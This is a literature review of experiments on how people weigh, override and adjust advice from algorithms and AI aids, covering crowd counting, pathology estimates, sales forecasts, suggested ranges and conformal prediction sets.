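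These aids gave point estimates and were free to use. Researchers have varied the difficulty of the task, the time allowed, the label on the advice, and the information available to the person but not to the aid. There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers vary both the precision and the cost of an aid that suggests ranges and also ask people beforehand whether they expect to follow it.

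### Difficult estimates

*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports three crowd-counting experiments with a total of about 1,500 online workers. Each participant saw ten photographs of crowds of 15 to 5,000 people. The easy photographs were enlarged quarters of the hard ones, which kept the subject matter nearly constant. After making a first estimate, the participant saw a suggested count that supposedly came from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from the average guess of 5,000 other people. Only the stated source differed between the two conditions. In the first two experiments, the suggestion was always the true count.

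In the first experiment, 530 participants each saw one of the two labels throughout. They gave the advice 0.15 more weight on hard photographs than on easy ones, or 0.08 more with all control variables included. The algorithm label added 0.11 to that weight on easy photographs and a further 0.036 on hard ones. In the second experiment, each of 514 participants saw both labels, and the algorithm's advantage on easy photographs shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.027. The extra advantage on hard photographs was almost the same, at 0.038.

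Relying more on an aid for harder tasks makes sense if the aid's accuracy suffers less than the person's. Suppose a person and a program both estimate sparse crowds with an error spread of 60, but on dense crowds the person's spread rises to 120 while the program's stays at 60. If their errors are independent, the best weight on the program rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Bogert and colleagues' participants were right to rely more on advice when the task was harder, though perhaps they didn't increase their reliance enough. If the program's errors also grew on dense crowds, the best weight on it would rise less, or not at all.

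In the third experiment, the suggested count was twice the true one for half of the photographs. On easy photographs, participants gave these inflated counts less weight than true counts, by 0.11 when they were told the advice came from a crowd and by about 0.15 when they were told it came from an algorithm. This difference was 0.146 smaller on hard photographs. If these figures all come from the same regression, as they appear to, the preference for good advice disappeared on the hard photographs. This is more worrying than the earlier results because participants relied on advice most on hard photographs, where they were least able to notice a very large error. Someone looking at 2,000 people may find 4,000 just as believable as the true count, even though they could easily see that 40 is wrong for a group of 20.

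Bogert and colleagues call the penalty for bad advice evidence that people are sensitive to its quality, which is fair for the easy photographs. Their averages for the first experiment exclude 14 participants whose weight never varied because they always adopted the advice or always ignored it. These participants are too few to change the averages much, but a safety engineer would want to know about someone who adopts every suggestion.

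People can learn to use an aid selectively. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang and colleagues (2022) told participants how accurate an algorithm was and gave them summaries of their own performance for comparison. Participants then mostly ignored the algorithm on easier problems and relied on it on harder ones. Ignoring it on easier problems is sensible if people can manage those problems alone, though it could look like under-reliance to someone who saw only those problems.

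People don't always rely more on algorithms when a task is harder. Bogert and colleagues cite one earlier study in which difficulty did not affect people's preference for algorithmic advice, and another in which people relied on algorithms less as tasks became harder. They argue that their own experiments controlled difficulty more precisely. But those experiments tested only one task, counting heads, which most people would expect a computer to do well.

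### Time pressure

Pathologists often have to estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample has too few. They usually estimate by eye, since counting takes too long. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated this percentage for 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a point prediction from an AI system. They had a time limit on half of the images. The AI was a real system trained on images from a single breast cancer dataset. It detected cells very accurately in about half of the study images and made substantial errors in the rest.

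The AI predictions improved accuracy overall and offset some of the harm that the time limit did to unaided estimates. But in about 7% of the aided estimates, an expert who had been right without help gave a wrong estimate after seeing a wrong prediction. The time limit didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the errors they caused larger. Experts also relied more on the system when they were short of time.

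That last finding alone does not show over-reliance, because the experts' unaided estimates got worse under the time limit and it made sense to give the system's predictions more weight. The larger errors matter, but they have to be weighed against the gains on other images.

For the 7% figure, Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one method of DNA sequencing needs at least that share of tumour cells. If the true share is 28%, moving from 27% to 24% counts as a harmful reversal, but moving from 28% to 60% does not. The 7% is a share of all aided estimates, including those where the system was right or the expert was initially wrong. If the expert was initially right and the system wrong in a fifth of all cases, an overall rate of 7% would mean that the expert gave way in 35% of those cases.

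Counting reversals can also overstate the AI system's influence, because experts who look at the same image twice, two weeks apart, will give different answers even without help. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite research in which pathologists' repeated assessments of the same biopsies had a correlation of only 0.61. Some of the reversals would therefore have happened without the AI system, but the experiment can't show how many because it had no group that repeated the task unaided. Comparing people with and without advice avoids this problem. Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of medical studies, by Lyell and Coiera (2017), in which wrong advice from a decision aid made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely.

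The same gap affects the study's measures of anchoring. One divides the size of the expert's change by the sum of that change and her final distance from the prediction. Like the absolute version of the weight of advice, it ignores the direction of the change, so it would count some of this ordinary drift as reliance on the system.

The other measure is a regression that predicts the aided estimate from the unaided estimate and the system's prediction. The two had nearly equal influence, with the expert's own estimate slightly ahead, and the researchers take this as confirmation of anchoring. But the system's prediction and the expert's second estimate both depend on how much tumour is in the image. Even if she ignored the system, its prediction would help to predict her second estimate whenever her first was noisy. A time limit that made first estimates noisier would therefore raise the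 system's apparent influence. The experts probably did use the predictions, since their accuracy improved, but how much is less certain than the regression implies.

Other research on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people depended more on automation when time was short and another in which they depended on it less. The effect probably depends on whether the deadline leaves people too little time to check a suggestion or too little time to read it and decide what to do with it.

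### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two well-known findings seem to contradict each other. In *Algorithm aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. Participants who had seen the model perform, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. But in *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person.

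The experiments differed in what participants knew about the algorithm and what alternatives they had. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had evidence of the model's mistakes, while Logg and colleagues' participants mostly had a label and a number. People who know nothing about an algorithm may trust it at first because they assume it is good at arithmetic, then quickly lose that trust when it makes a mistake they didn't expect. Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's and still prefer their own judgement to both.

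In Bogert and colleagues' third experiment, participants gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm than to advice labelled as coming from a crowd, but they also penalised the algorithm more heavily for an inflated count, by an extra 0.035. Even when the advice was twice the true count, they still gave the algorithm 0.059 more weight than the crowd on easy photographs. They seem to have applied the penalty without being shown the true count, with only the photograph to check the advice against.

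The adviser's label can also make no difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave nearly 200 people apartment prices from a "model" and nearly 200 others the same prices from a "human expert", and the two groups gave the advice about the same weight. The researchers think their result differed from Logg's earlier findings because their participants saw twelve of the adviser's prices and could form a view of its quality. That is plausible, but participants don't seem to have been learning the actual prices by that stage, so they could judge the adviser only by whether its prices looked reasonable. The human adviser was also more attractive, because it was an expert on apartment prices rather than an unnamed person, and many people would expect such an expert to do at least as well as a formula.

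Appreciation also depends on the kind of question. Bogert and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred human advice about medicine and human predictions of how funny they would find a joke. Most of the evidence for appreciation comes from questions with numerical answers, so appreciation is the better starting assumption when a person sees a suggested number from an unfamiliar program. But appreciation is only a preference for one adviser over another, so it doesn't show whether she gives the number enough weight. In Bogert and colleagues' first experiment, participants gave the algorithm 0.11 more weight than the crowd, but still gave too little weight to a number that was always correct, though they had no way of knowing that it was.

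### Confidence and expertise

The best weight to give an aid depends on a person's own accuracy, which she has to estimate. If the crowd counter's error spread is 100 but she believes it is 60, the same as the program's, she will give the program's count a weight of 0.5 when the best weight is 0.735. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and Its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, argued that this kind of mistake is one reason people neglect statistical aids. Their participants predicted prospective jurors' attitudes to physician-assisted suicide and could consult a statistical formula, and their overconfidence was hard to reduce. The answers were categories, but the same reasoning applies to quantities.

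Rosbach and colleagues' pathology experts fit this account. Those with more years in the field relied less on the AI system, and so did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. They were right to do so only if they were also more accurate, which neither experience nor confidence guarantees. The study sorted 28 people into four bands of experience, so a few individuals could account for much of the link between experience and reliance. Rosbach and colleagues cite an older study in which less experienced doctors were more likely to revise a diagnosis when a decision aid disagreed with them.

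Logg and colleagues found that professionals who regularly make forecasts relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and lost accuracy as a result. This is under-reliance by the accuracy standard, and such professionals are the people an organisation would be most likely to put in charge of checking a program. But Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which general practitioners assessing cancer risk gave an AI system an average weight of about 0.54, more than people usually give an adviser.

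Skill at the task mattered less than Bogert and colleagues expected. They thought that participants who counted crowds accurately would be especially inclined to prefer the algorithm's advice to that of 5,000 other people, since a good counter has little reason to listen to worse ones. They found no significant difference of this kind in any of the three experiments. An apparent effect in the first two came from a few extreme values. Participants who counted well may not have known that they were good at it.

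Confidence also comes partly from using an aid. In Bogert and colleagues' first experiment, people who received the supposed algorithm's advice became slightly more confident in their *first* estimates than people who received the crowd's, by about 0.1 on a four-point scale. The groups hadn't differed on the first photograph, before anyone had seen advice. The algorithm group spent slightly less time on its first estimates, which were no more accurate. Rosbach and colleagues similarly found that experts who were more confident in their aided estimates had relied more on the AI system. They may have relied on it because they felt sure it was right, or felt sure because they had ended up agreeing with it, and the data can't separate the two.

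This resembles a result from the July 2026 film experiments, where access to a usually wrong AI model nearly ended people's willingness to say "I don't know". Those were factual questions, so the result doesn't carry over directly to estimates. A person guessing a price has no obvious point at which to give up, and her uncertainty would have to show in some other way, such as a wide range.

### Information that the aid lacks

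The best argument for letting people override a program is that they sometimes have information it doesn't use. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested a simple case. Their model added $350,000 to an apartment's price for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so it overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms. Every participant could see the layout on the screen. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who had the model's price estimated this apartment's price more accurately than the model did, but less accurately than people who had no model.

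Participants moved away from the model's bad suggestion, but not far enough. On typical apartments, they strayed too far from suggestions that were better than their own estimates. Someone who always moved the same fraction of the way from her own price to the model's would make both errors without being stubborn or gullible.

Seeing how the model worked didn't help people catch its mistake. For an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, participants who could see the model's formula stayed closer to its inflated price than those who saw only the price. The same happened in a second experiment, which cut prices to a tenth to bring them closer to the American average, but not in a third, where people priced the apartments before they saw the model. The researchers proposed that a screen full of coefficients distracted people from the odd layout. In a fourth experiment, an explicit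 warning about the layout removed the difference, which supports this explanation.

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, use the term "naïve advice weighting" for the habit of averaging one's own prediction with an algorithm's at the same weight each time, whether or not one knows something valuable that the algorithm doesn't. In their first experiment, participants saw an algorithm's point predictions while predicting demand for 20 products. They tended to weight the advice in this way, which increased their prediction error by between 20% and 61%.

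One habit can cause both over-reliance and under-reliance in the same person. In an invented example, a shop manager has a program that forecasts weekly sales from past sales. The forecast doesn't account for a festival next week, but the manager knows about it and expects the extra customers to buy about 55 more units.

| | Ordinary week | Festival week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual sales | 105 | 160 |
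| Program's forecast | 100 | 100 |
| Manager's own forecast | 130 | 150 |
| Halfway between the two forecasts | 115 | 125 |
| Program's forecast plus expected festival sales | 100 | 155 |

In the ordinary week, the manager has no information that the program lacks. By going halfway between her forecast and the program's, she adds her own error to a good forecast and misses by 10 instead of 5. In the festival week, she has the information that the program lacks, but going halfway discounts much of it. She misses by 35, although her own forecast would have missed by only 10. She gives the program too little weight when it is reliable. When it isn't, she gives it too much, so people rely too heavily on the algorithm when their own knowledge is most useful.

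No single weight would fix this. A manager who gave the program's forecast more weight would do better in ordinary weeks and worse during festivals. Even if she changed the weight each week, she would do worse than with the method in the last row, which keeps everything the program has learned from past sales and adds only what it has missed. In a later experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues trained people in a method close to this one, and the training cut prediction error by 34%.

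To use it, the manager has to know what the program has already taken into account. If its forecast includes the festival and she adds another 55 units, she counts the festival twice. In Balakrishnan and colleagues' second experiment, showing people which features the algorithm used reduced their prediction error by 25%, even though its inner workings stayed hidden. A list of features helps a person see where her own knowledge might add something. The apartment experiments, where more information about the model made people worse at correcting it, instead showed people the coefficients, which explain how to reproduce the model's answer. People could infer from these that the model ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, but they had to work that out for themselves.

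Averaging may also be a reasonable habit that people carry over from situations where it works. When two estimators have similar evidence and independent errors, the midpoint is hard to improve on, and most advice between people roughly meets those conditions. Love and colleagues' participants had no private information about the coloured pixels, so they lost little accuracy by averaging steadily. The habit reduces accuracy much more when the value of a person's own knowledge varies a lot from case to case.

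Radiologists are a harder test for automated advice because they know their field and often know more about the patient than an AI system does. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave radiologists AI predictions, information about the case that the AI system lacked, or both. The extra information improved their performance, but on average the AI predictions did not.

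The explanation in the paper's original abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), is that radiologists gave the AI system's information too little weight compared with their own and ignored the overlap between the two. These mistakes were serious enough that the researchers thought it better to give most cases either to a radiologist or to the AI system, and few to a radiologist with AI help. By this account, radiologists under-relied on the aid on average. Balakrishnan and colleagues' participants under-relied on advice for some products and over-relied on it for others, which a study reporting only the average weight they gave the advice would have missed.

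### Overrides of sales forecasts at work

These experiments imitate a long-standing practice at companies that supply shops and factories. Software produces a statistical forecast of demand for each product, and a planner accepts it or types in a different number. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four such companies. In three of the four, the planners' changes improved accuracy on average.

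The average covered adjustments with very different effects. Large adjustments tended to improve forecasts most, while small ones often made them worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction.

The difference in size probably arises because planners make large changes when they know something specific, such as that a big customer has cancelled an order, while changes of a few per cent are more often a matter of taste. If so, the planners could tell to some extent when the software was wrong. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen doubted that users of a better aid could do this. The planners then lost part of the benefit by adjusting forecasts that were fine. They used the aid selectively, as in Liang and colleagues' experiments, but intervened too readily.

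The trouble with upward adjustments is harder to explain by how people weigh advice, because naïve averaging makes people stop short of the right answer but shouldn't send them in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues attribute the pattern to optimism. Planners may also want a high forecast because running out of a product can bring more complaints than having some left over. Participants in a pricing experiment have no such stake, so laboratory studies will tend to miss this reason for overriding an aid.

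In a later field experiment, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied merchants at a car parts retailer who could override a data-driven tool for deciding what to stock. They found that the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. The merchants were making stocking decisions rather than forecasts, and profit depends on more than accuracy. Still, they were experienced, knew their products and could have accepted the tool's recommendations.

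Company records like those Fildes and colleagues used don't include the planners' own first estimates. When a planner leaves a forecast unchanged, she may have checked it and agreed, trusted it without checking, or run out of time.

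## How people change a range they are given

A planner who overrides a point forecast can only raise or lower it. When software suggests a range, she has more options, and they express different kinds of disagreement. Suppose the counting program suggests that there are 590 to 650 people in the photograph. The crowd counter could respond in any of these ways:

| Response | Example answer | Midpoint | Width |
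| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adopt the range | 590 to 650 | 620 | 60 |
| Shift it | 550 to 610 | 580 | 60 |
| Narrow it | 605 to 635 | 620 | 30 |
| Widen it | 560 to 680 | 620 | 120 |
| Replace it | 400 to 500 | 450 | 100 |
| Pick a number inside it | 600 | | |
| Pick a number outside it | 560 | | |

If the user shifts the whole range down, she thinks the program has counted too many people but accepts its claim about how far off it might be. If she narrows or widens the range around the same midpoint, she accepts the count but disputes the uncertainty. If she replaces the range, she usually disputes both. A single number inside the range is consistent with the suggestion but doesn't show how sure she is. A number outside it needn't mean that she distrusts the program, because even a well-calibrated 80% range misses the true value one time in five, and she may think this is one of those times.

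Many answers change both the midpoint and the width of the suggested range. If someone lowers only the upper bound, from 650 to 630, the midpoint falls by 10 and the width by 20, although the person may just have wanted to rule out the highest counts. A researcher who records only that the person moved a bound can't tell which part of the suggestion they disagreed with.

### What each change does to coverage

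Suppose a program's errors follow a bell curve and its 95% ranges contain the true value 95% of the time. If a person with no useful information of her own narrows those ranges by a quarter, their coverage (how often they contain the true value) falls to 86%. If she halves them, it falls to 67%. Shifting the original ranges by a quarter of their width, in a direction unrelated to the truth, cuts coverage to 83%. Widening the original ranges by a quarter raises it to almost 99%. Narrowing loses more coverage than widening gains, so if she narrows half of the ranges by a quarter and widens the other half by a quarter, coverage falls to 92%, even though the average width hasn't changed.

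Useful information can justify a narrower range. If the crowd counter's errors are independent of the program's, combining the two estimates reduces the error spread from 60 for the program alone to 51. She should then make the program's range about 14% narrower and shift it towards her own estimate. If their errors are correlated at 0.5, she has almost no reason to narrow it.

To justify narrowing a suggested range, a person needs either evidence that the program lacks or a reason to think its ranges are generally too wide. New evidence would usually move the midpoint too. A person who narrows the range but keeps the midpoint claims to have a better measure of the program's accuracy than its own record, which is hard to justify unless her own estimate happened to match the program's.

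### Distrust and narrowing

Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2013), in *Antecedents and effects of trust in forecasting advice*, ran two experiments on how people treat ranges suggested by a forecasting support system, which is software whose forecasts the user can change. The ranges were for time series, which are values of a quantity recorded at regular intervals. The researchers examined how much people said they trusted the suggestions, whether this trust was related to the changes they made, and how those changes affected calibration.

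*Trusting Forecasts* (Önkal, Gönül and De Baets, 2019) summarises experiments in which people trusted the system less when the series was noisy or had an upward or downward trend. They trusted it more when its forecasts came with explanations, and when the ends of the range were labelled "best case" and "worst case" instead of upper and lower bounds. Adding a point forecast to the range did not change their trust.

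The main result was that people who did not trust the system tended to narrow its ranges, which made the ranges less well calibrated. This is odd because narrowing a range assumes the forecast is more precise than the system indicated, whereas people who distrust a forecast should expect larger errors and widen the range.

One explanation is that a person who distrusts the system relies on her own sense of how wide the range should be. Unaided ranges are usually too narrow, so her changes would narrow the suggested range, even if it was well calibrated. A post on Columbia University's statistical modelling blog, *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), proposes that people first write down a range that feels reasonable and then deliberately widen it. In its hypothetical example, an average person's 50% ranges contain the true value 33% of the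 time. If errors follow a bell curve, that person would have to widen those ranges by nearly 60% to make them accurate.

Noise may also help to explain the link between distrust and narrowing. It makes future values harder to predict, so a good system gives wider ranges for noisy series. People may find these ranges too vague to be useful, and so both distrust the system and narrow the ranges. They may also see patterns in the noise and conclude that they can predict part of what the system treats as chance. *Trusting Forecasts* lists seeing such patterns as one reason for unnecessary adjustments. In both cases, people would trust the system less because its ranges accurately reflected the uncertainty. But Goodwin and colleagues found an association, so their result doesn't establish that making people trust a system more would stop them from narrowing its ranges.

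The "best case" and "worst case" labels increased trust, and if more trust makes people narrow the range less, the labels could preserve coverage. But the lower end of an 80% or 95% range is not the worst case, since the true value will sometimes fall below it. A shop manager who believes the label might report a better range but keep too little cash in reserve for a bad month.

### Forecasts that someone has already adjusted

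In many companies, several people in turn can change a forecast, which risks two of them adjusting for the same event. Later users could also be more willing to leave the forecast alone because they know someone has checked it. Önkal, Gönül and Lawrence (2008), in *Judgmental Adjustments of Previously Adjusted Forecasts*, tested the second possibility with business students at Bilkent University in Turkey. They cite an earlier experiment in which people who had helped to choose the forecasting method changed 16% of its forecasts, while people with little involvement changed 37%.

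The first study had 86 participants. Each saw 18 graphs of what the researchers described as weekly stock prices, though a simple formula had generated them from a fixed trend and random noise. Each graph showed 25 weeks of prices, then a suggested point forecast and 95% range for week 26, both calculated by a statistical method. Participants could change either by clicking on the graph, or leave both unchanged. Everyone saw the same forecasts, but half read that they came straight from "state of the art" software, and half that an expert had reviewed and adjusted them.

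Participants changed 84% of the ranges they thought were unadjusted and 79% of those they thought an expert had adjusted. The difference is less than one range per person. The reported significance test also seems to treat each person's 18 answers as if they came from 18 different people, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. Participants changed about 72% to 73% of the point forecasts in both groups, with no significant difference between the groups.

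The high rate of changes is more striking than the effect of the label. Participants had no news about the supposed companies, only the prices that the software had also used, so they had little basis for changing the widths. Yet when they changed a range, its width changed by 22% to 24% on average. Önkal and colleagues measured the size of these changes but not their direction, so the average doesn't show whether people narrowed the ranges, as Goodwin and colleagues later found, or widened them.

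After the changes, about 93% of the ranges still scored a hit, compared with the intended 95%. The researchers counted a hit when the range contained the *expected* price for week 26, meaning the trend without the random noise. A range centred on the expected price would score a hit no matter how much someone narrowed it, whereas real prices would scatter around that value and often fall outside a narrow range. The hit rate is therefore weak evidence of how often these ranges would have contained the real price.

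The 128 students in the second study saw forecasts that a stock-price expert had actually adjusted. Some also saw her explanations, the original statistical forecasts, or both.

| What participants saw | Ranges changed | Average change in width, where changed | Hit rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adjusted forecast only | 88% | 27% | 86% |
| Adjusted and original forecasts | 85% | 17% | 93% |
| Adjusted forecast and explanation | 69% | 22% | 90% |
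| Adjusted and original forecasts and explanation | 65% | 17% | 95% |

Explanations made people much more likely to leave a range alone. People who saw the original forecast changed ranges about as often as those who didn't, but they made smaller changes and had a higher hit rate. The paper's text reports no corresponding differences in hit rates, but its table shows highly significant ones. Participants said the original forecast gave them a starting point for judging the adjusted one. It may have shown them how wide the statistical range was before the expert changed it.

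The explanations led people to accept adjustments that had no value. The expert's forecasts were slightly, but not significantly, less accurate than the originals, because the made-up prices suited the statistical method better than an expert's knowledge of real markets did. Participants who accepted her ranges were still better off than if they had made poor changes of their own. But greater acceptance alone doesn't show that the explanations helped them judge whether her adjustments were sound.

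### Choosing from a short list

When a question has distinct possible answers, such as which object appears in a photograph, software can express uncertainty by giving a short list of them, called a prediction set. Researchers have tested what happens when people must choose from the list and when they can choose an answer outside it.

Most of these lists come from conformal prediction, a method that can also produce ranges. Suppose a developer tests a counting program on 99 new photographs whose true counts she knows. She sorts the program's errors from smallest to largest, and the 90th is 100 people. The program then gives ranges that extend 100 people either side of its count. If the next photograph comes from the same source as the test photographs, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all the errors, so the range has a 90% chance of containing the true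 count. This holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve. For lists, the developer replaces the size of the error with a score that is high when the model gave the true answer a low probability. The program then lists every answer that scores below a threshold, so the list is usually short when the model is confident and long when it isn't.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, asked 2,751 online participants to sort photographs into 16 categories. In the strict version, participants had to choose from the suggested list. In the lenient version, they could also pick "Other" and give any answer. Participants were right 76% of the time without help, and the model's top answer was right 85% of the time. Participants were more accurate with the strict version than with the lenient one at all the coverage levels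 that gave competitive results.

People were less accurate in the lenient version, even though it let them choose the right answer when the list lacked it. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) explain that people succeeded with a list that lacked the right answer less often than they failed with a list that contained it. This explanation is incomplete because these failures include wrong choices from the list, which people could also have made in the strict version. Letting people leave the list lowers accuracy only if they lose more right answers by leaving lists from which they would have chosen correctly than they gain by leaving lists that lack the right answer.

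When coverage is high, the lenient version, which lets people answer outside the list, can easily lead to more mistakes than the strict version. With 1,000 photographs and 95% coverage, 950 lists contain the right answer and 50 don't. Suppose people with the lenient version answer correctly in 20 of the 50 bad cases, which would be impressive. If they also leave just 30 of the 950 good lists when they would have chosen correctly from them, they make 10 more mistakes than under the strict version.

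The strict version can cause mistakes that average accuracy doesn't show. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) define harm as a case that a person would have got right alone but gets wrong with the system, for example because the list excludes the correct answer. Using data from two studies with human participants, they found a trade-off between raising average accuracy and avoiding this harm. A hospital might accept a few such cases for a large gain in accuracy, but a doctor who knew the list was wrong would still have to choose from it and could not prevent the mistake.

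### Lists that grow with uncertainty

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, left people free to ignore a model's list of suggested answers. In a randomised trial, 450 online participants identified objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, emotions in Reddit comments, or the type of thing a name referred to. A third had no help, a third saw the model's top three answers, and a third saw a list whose length varied with the model's uncertainty. The researchers made both kinds of list contain the right answer equally often, and told participants how often that was.

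People with variable lists were more accurate than people with fixed lists on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. Variable lists averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 answers, and they helped most when they contained only one answer. They were shorter on average than fixed lists and more informative about the model's uncertainty, and the trial can't show how much each difference contributed. When the researchers gave 50 other people longer variable lists for the emotion task, averaging 2.8 answers instead of 2.5, accuracy fell from 59% to 57%.

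Participants with variable lists chose an answer from the list 95%, 92% and 99% of the time on the three tasks, almost the same as the stated coverage of 94%, 92% and 98%. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that variable lists may help people see when to trust them, but similar rates don't show that people rejected the lists that lacked the correct answer. Someone who rejects 5% of lists at random will nearly always reject lists that contain the correct answer, and would do better to choose from the list every time. On the emotion and name tasks, people with variable lists were still less accurate than the model's top answer alone.

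Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, found less benefit from conformal lists in a harder task. Their 600 participants chose each photograph's label from 1,000 categories and could search for answers outside the list. On ordinary photographs, participants were less accurate with conformal lists than with displays of the model's most probable answers. The lists helped with photographs that the researchers had blurred or covered with artificial snow or frost, where the model's top answers were often wrong.

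The two experiments used very different lists. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the lists averaged about 3 answers for the easiest group of photographs and 91 for the hardest. The competing displays also showed the model's probability for each answer, which Cresswell and colleagues did not show to any participant. Users given a long list without probabilities have to do most of the work of choosing an answer themselves.

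How much the length of a list matters depends on what the user can do with it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme kinds of user. An expert who always recognises the right answer when she sees it is right as often as the list contains it, however long the list is. For someone who picks from the list at random, that rate is divided by the number of answers, so she is right 20% of the time with a list of five that always contains the right one.

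One reason to be cautious about applying the results to quantities is that a person may recognise a teapot when she sees the word on a list, but she can't look at 590 to 650 and recognise 612 as the right count. Forcing people to stay within a range might also do less harm than forcing them to choose from a list. If the right answer isn't on the list, everyone who must choose from it is wrong. But if a range ends at 650 and the true count is 655, someone who must stay inside it can still answer 650 and miss by only 5.

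None of these experiments asked people to add answers to the list or remove them. Participants gave one answer each, which corresponds to picking a single number inside or outside a suggested range. The results are therefore relevant to whether people override a suggestion, but not to whether they narrow a range. Cresswell and colleagues leave numerical predictions and time series for future research.

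### What average coverage leaves undecided

The guarantee in conformal prediction, whether for a list or a range, applies to an average over many cases. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) stress in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that it doesn't give the probability that a particular list contains the right answer. They consider it a mistake to describe the guarantee as "personalized", as some published work does.

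If four fifths of photographs show sparse crowds, ranges that extend 100 people either side of the counting program's count could reach 90% coverage by containing the true count for 98% of sparse crowds and 58% of dense ones. Someone who looks at a dense crowd and believes the range is 90% likely to be right will be far too confident. Researchers can guarantee coverage separately for groups such as sparse and dense crowds, but this takes more data, and no method can guarantee it for every individual case without further assumptions.

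Even if the probability were right for the case at hand, the user would still have to decide what to do. As Hullman and colleagues point out, a prediction set doesn't show which of its answers are more credible. Suppose a shop manager sees a range of 80 to 140 for next week's sales, and an unsold unit costs her as much as a missed sale. With that same range, she should order about 90 if sales of around 90 are by far the most likely, but 110 if all values in the range are equally likely.

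One way to choose is to assume that the true value lies in the range and take the action with the least bad worst outcome. The manager would order 110, because she could then be wrong by at most 30. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) calls this rule a natural instinct, but examines what kind of guarantee would justify it. The rule can be expensive when sales are usually close to 90, and it ignores values outside the range. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) instead proposes planning for the worst distribution of outcomes consistent with the coverage guarantee, which allows some outcomes to fall outside the range. Hullman and colleagues accept that prediction sets suit people who want to guard against the worst case, but many decisions call for a different balance of risks.

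A high-coverage list may not lead to the most accurate answers. De Toni and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, whose probabilities are 40%, 35% and 25%. The person using the list often confuses the most likely answer with the other two but never confuses those two with each other. If the list contains all three, she is right 49% of the time. If it leaves out the most likely answer, it contains the right answer only 60% of the time, but she always picks the right answer when it is there, so she is right 60% of the time. The best list depends on the mistakes its user makes, which conformal prediction doesn't take into account.

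The limits of average coverage also give people a legitimate reason to change a range's width. If errors within each type of crowd follow a bell curve, a user could narrow the range to about 71 people either side of the estimated count for sparse crowds and widen it to about 204 for dense ones. The ranges would then contain the true count 90% of the time for both types, and their average width would hardly change. This requires widening the range where the quantity is hard to predict, but Goodwin and colleagues' participants distrusted the system more when the series was noisy, and people who distrusted it tended to narrow its ranges.

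## How the aid's precision affects whether it is followed

People can adjust the width of a suggested range, but the width may also affect whether they follow the suggestion at all. Reducing a program's error spread, the typical size of its errors, requires building a better program, whereas a developer can change its stated precision much more easily by narrowing the ranges.

If a program's errors follow a bell curve, a well-calibrated 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the estimate. The counting program's errors have a standard deviation of 60, so its 80% range around a count of 620 should run from about 543 to 697. A range of 590 to 650 would be right only if the standard deviation were 23. The crowd counter sees the range but usually not the standard deviation, so she can't tell whether a narrow range is justified. If narrow ranges persuade people, a developer can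 get them to rely more on a program by narrowing its ranges, without making it any more accurate.

### Being right and being useful

A forecast that inflation will be between 2% and 20% is probably right, but it doesn't help anyone choose a mortgage. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, argue that people who give estimates have to trade accuracy against informativeness. They measure accuracy relative to the width of the range:

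normalised error = (true value − midpoint) / width

A range contains the true value when its normalised error is between −0.5 and 0.5. Widening the range brings this error closer to zero but makes the range less informative.

In one of their earlier experiments, the researchers told people that 159 countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987 and asked them to compare two estimates of that number.

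| | Narrow range | Wide range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bounds | 140 to 150 | 50 to 300 |
| Midpoint | 145 | 175 |
| Width | 10 | 250 |
| Normalised error | 14 / 10 = 1.4 | −16 / 250 = −0.06 |
| Contains 159 | No | Yes |

Ninety percent of respondents judged the narrow range to be the better estimate, although only the wide range contained the correct answer, 159. The midpoints of the two ranges are about equally far from 159, so respondents seem to have accepted a small error to get a range 25 times narrower. That is reasonable if they wanted a number they could use.

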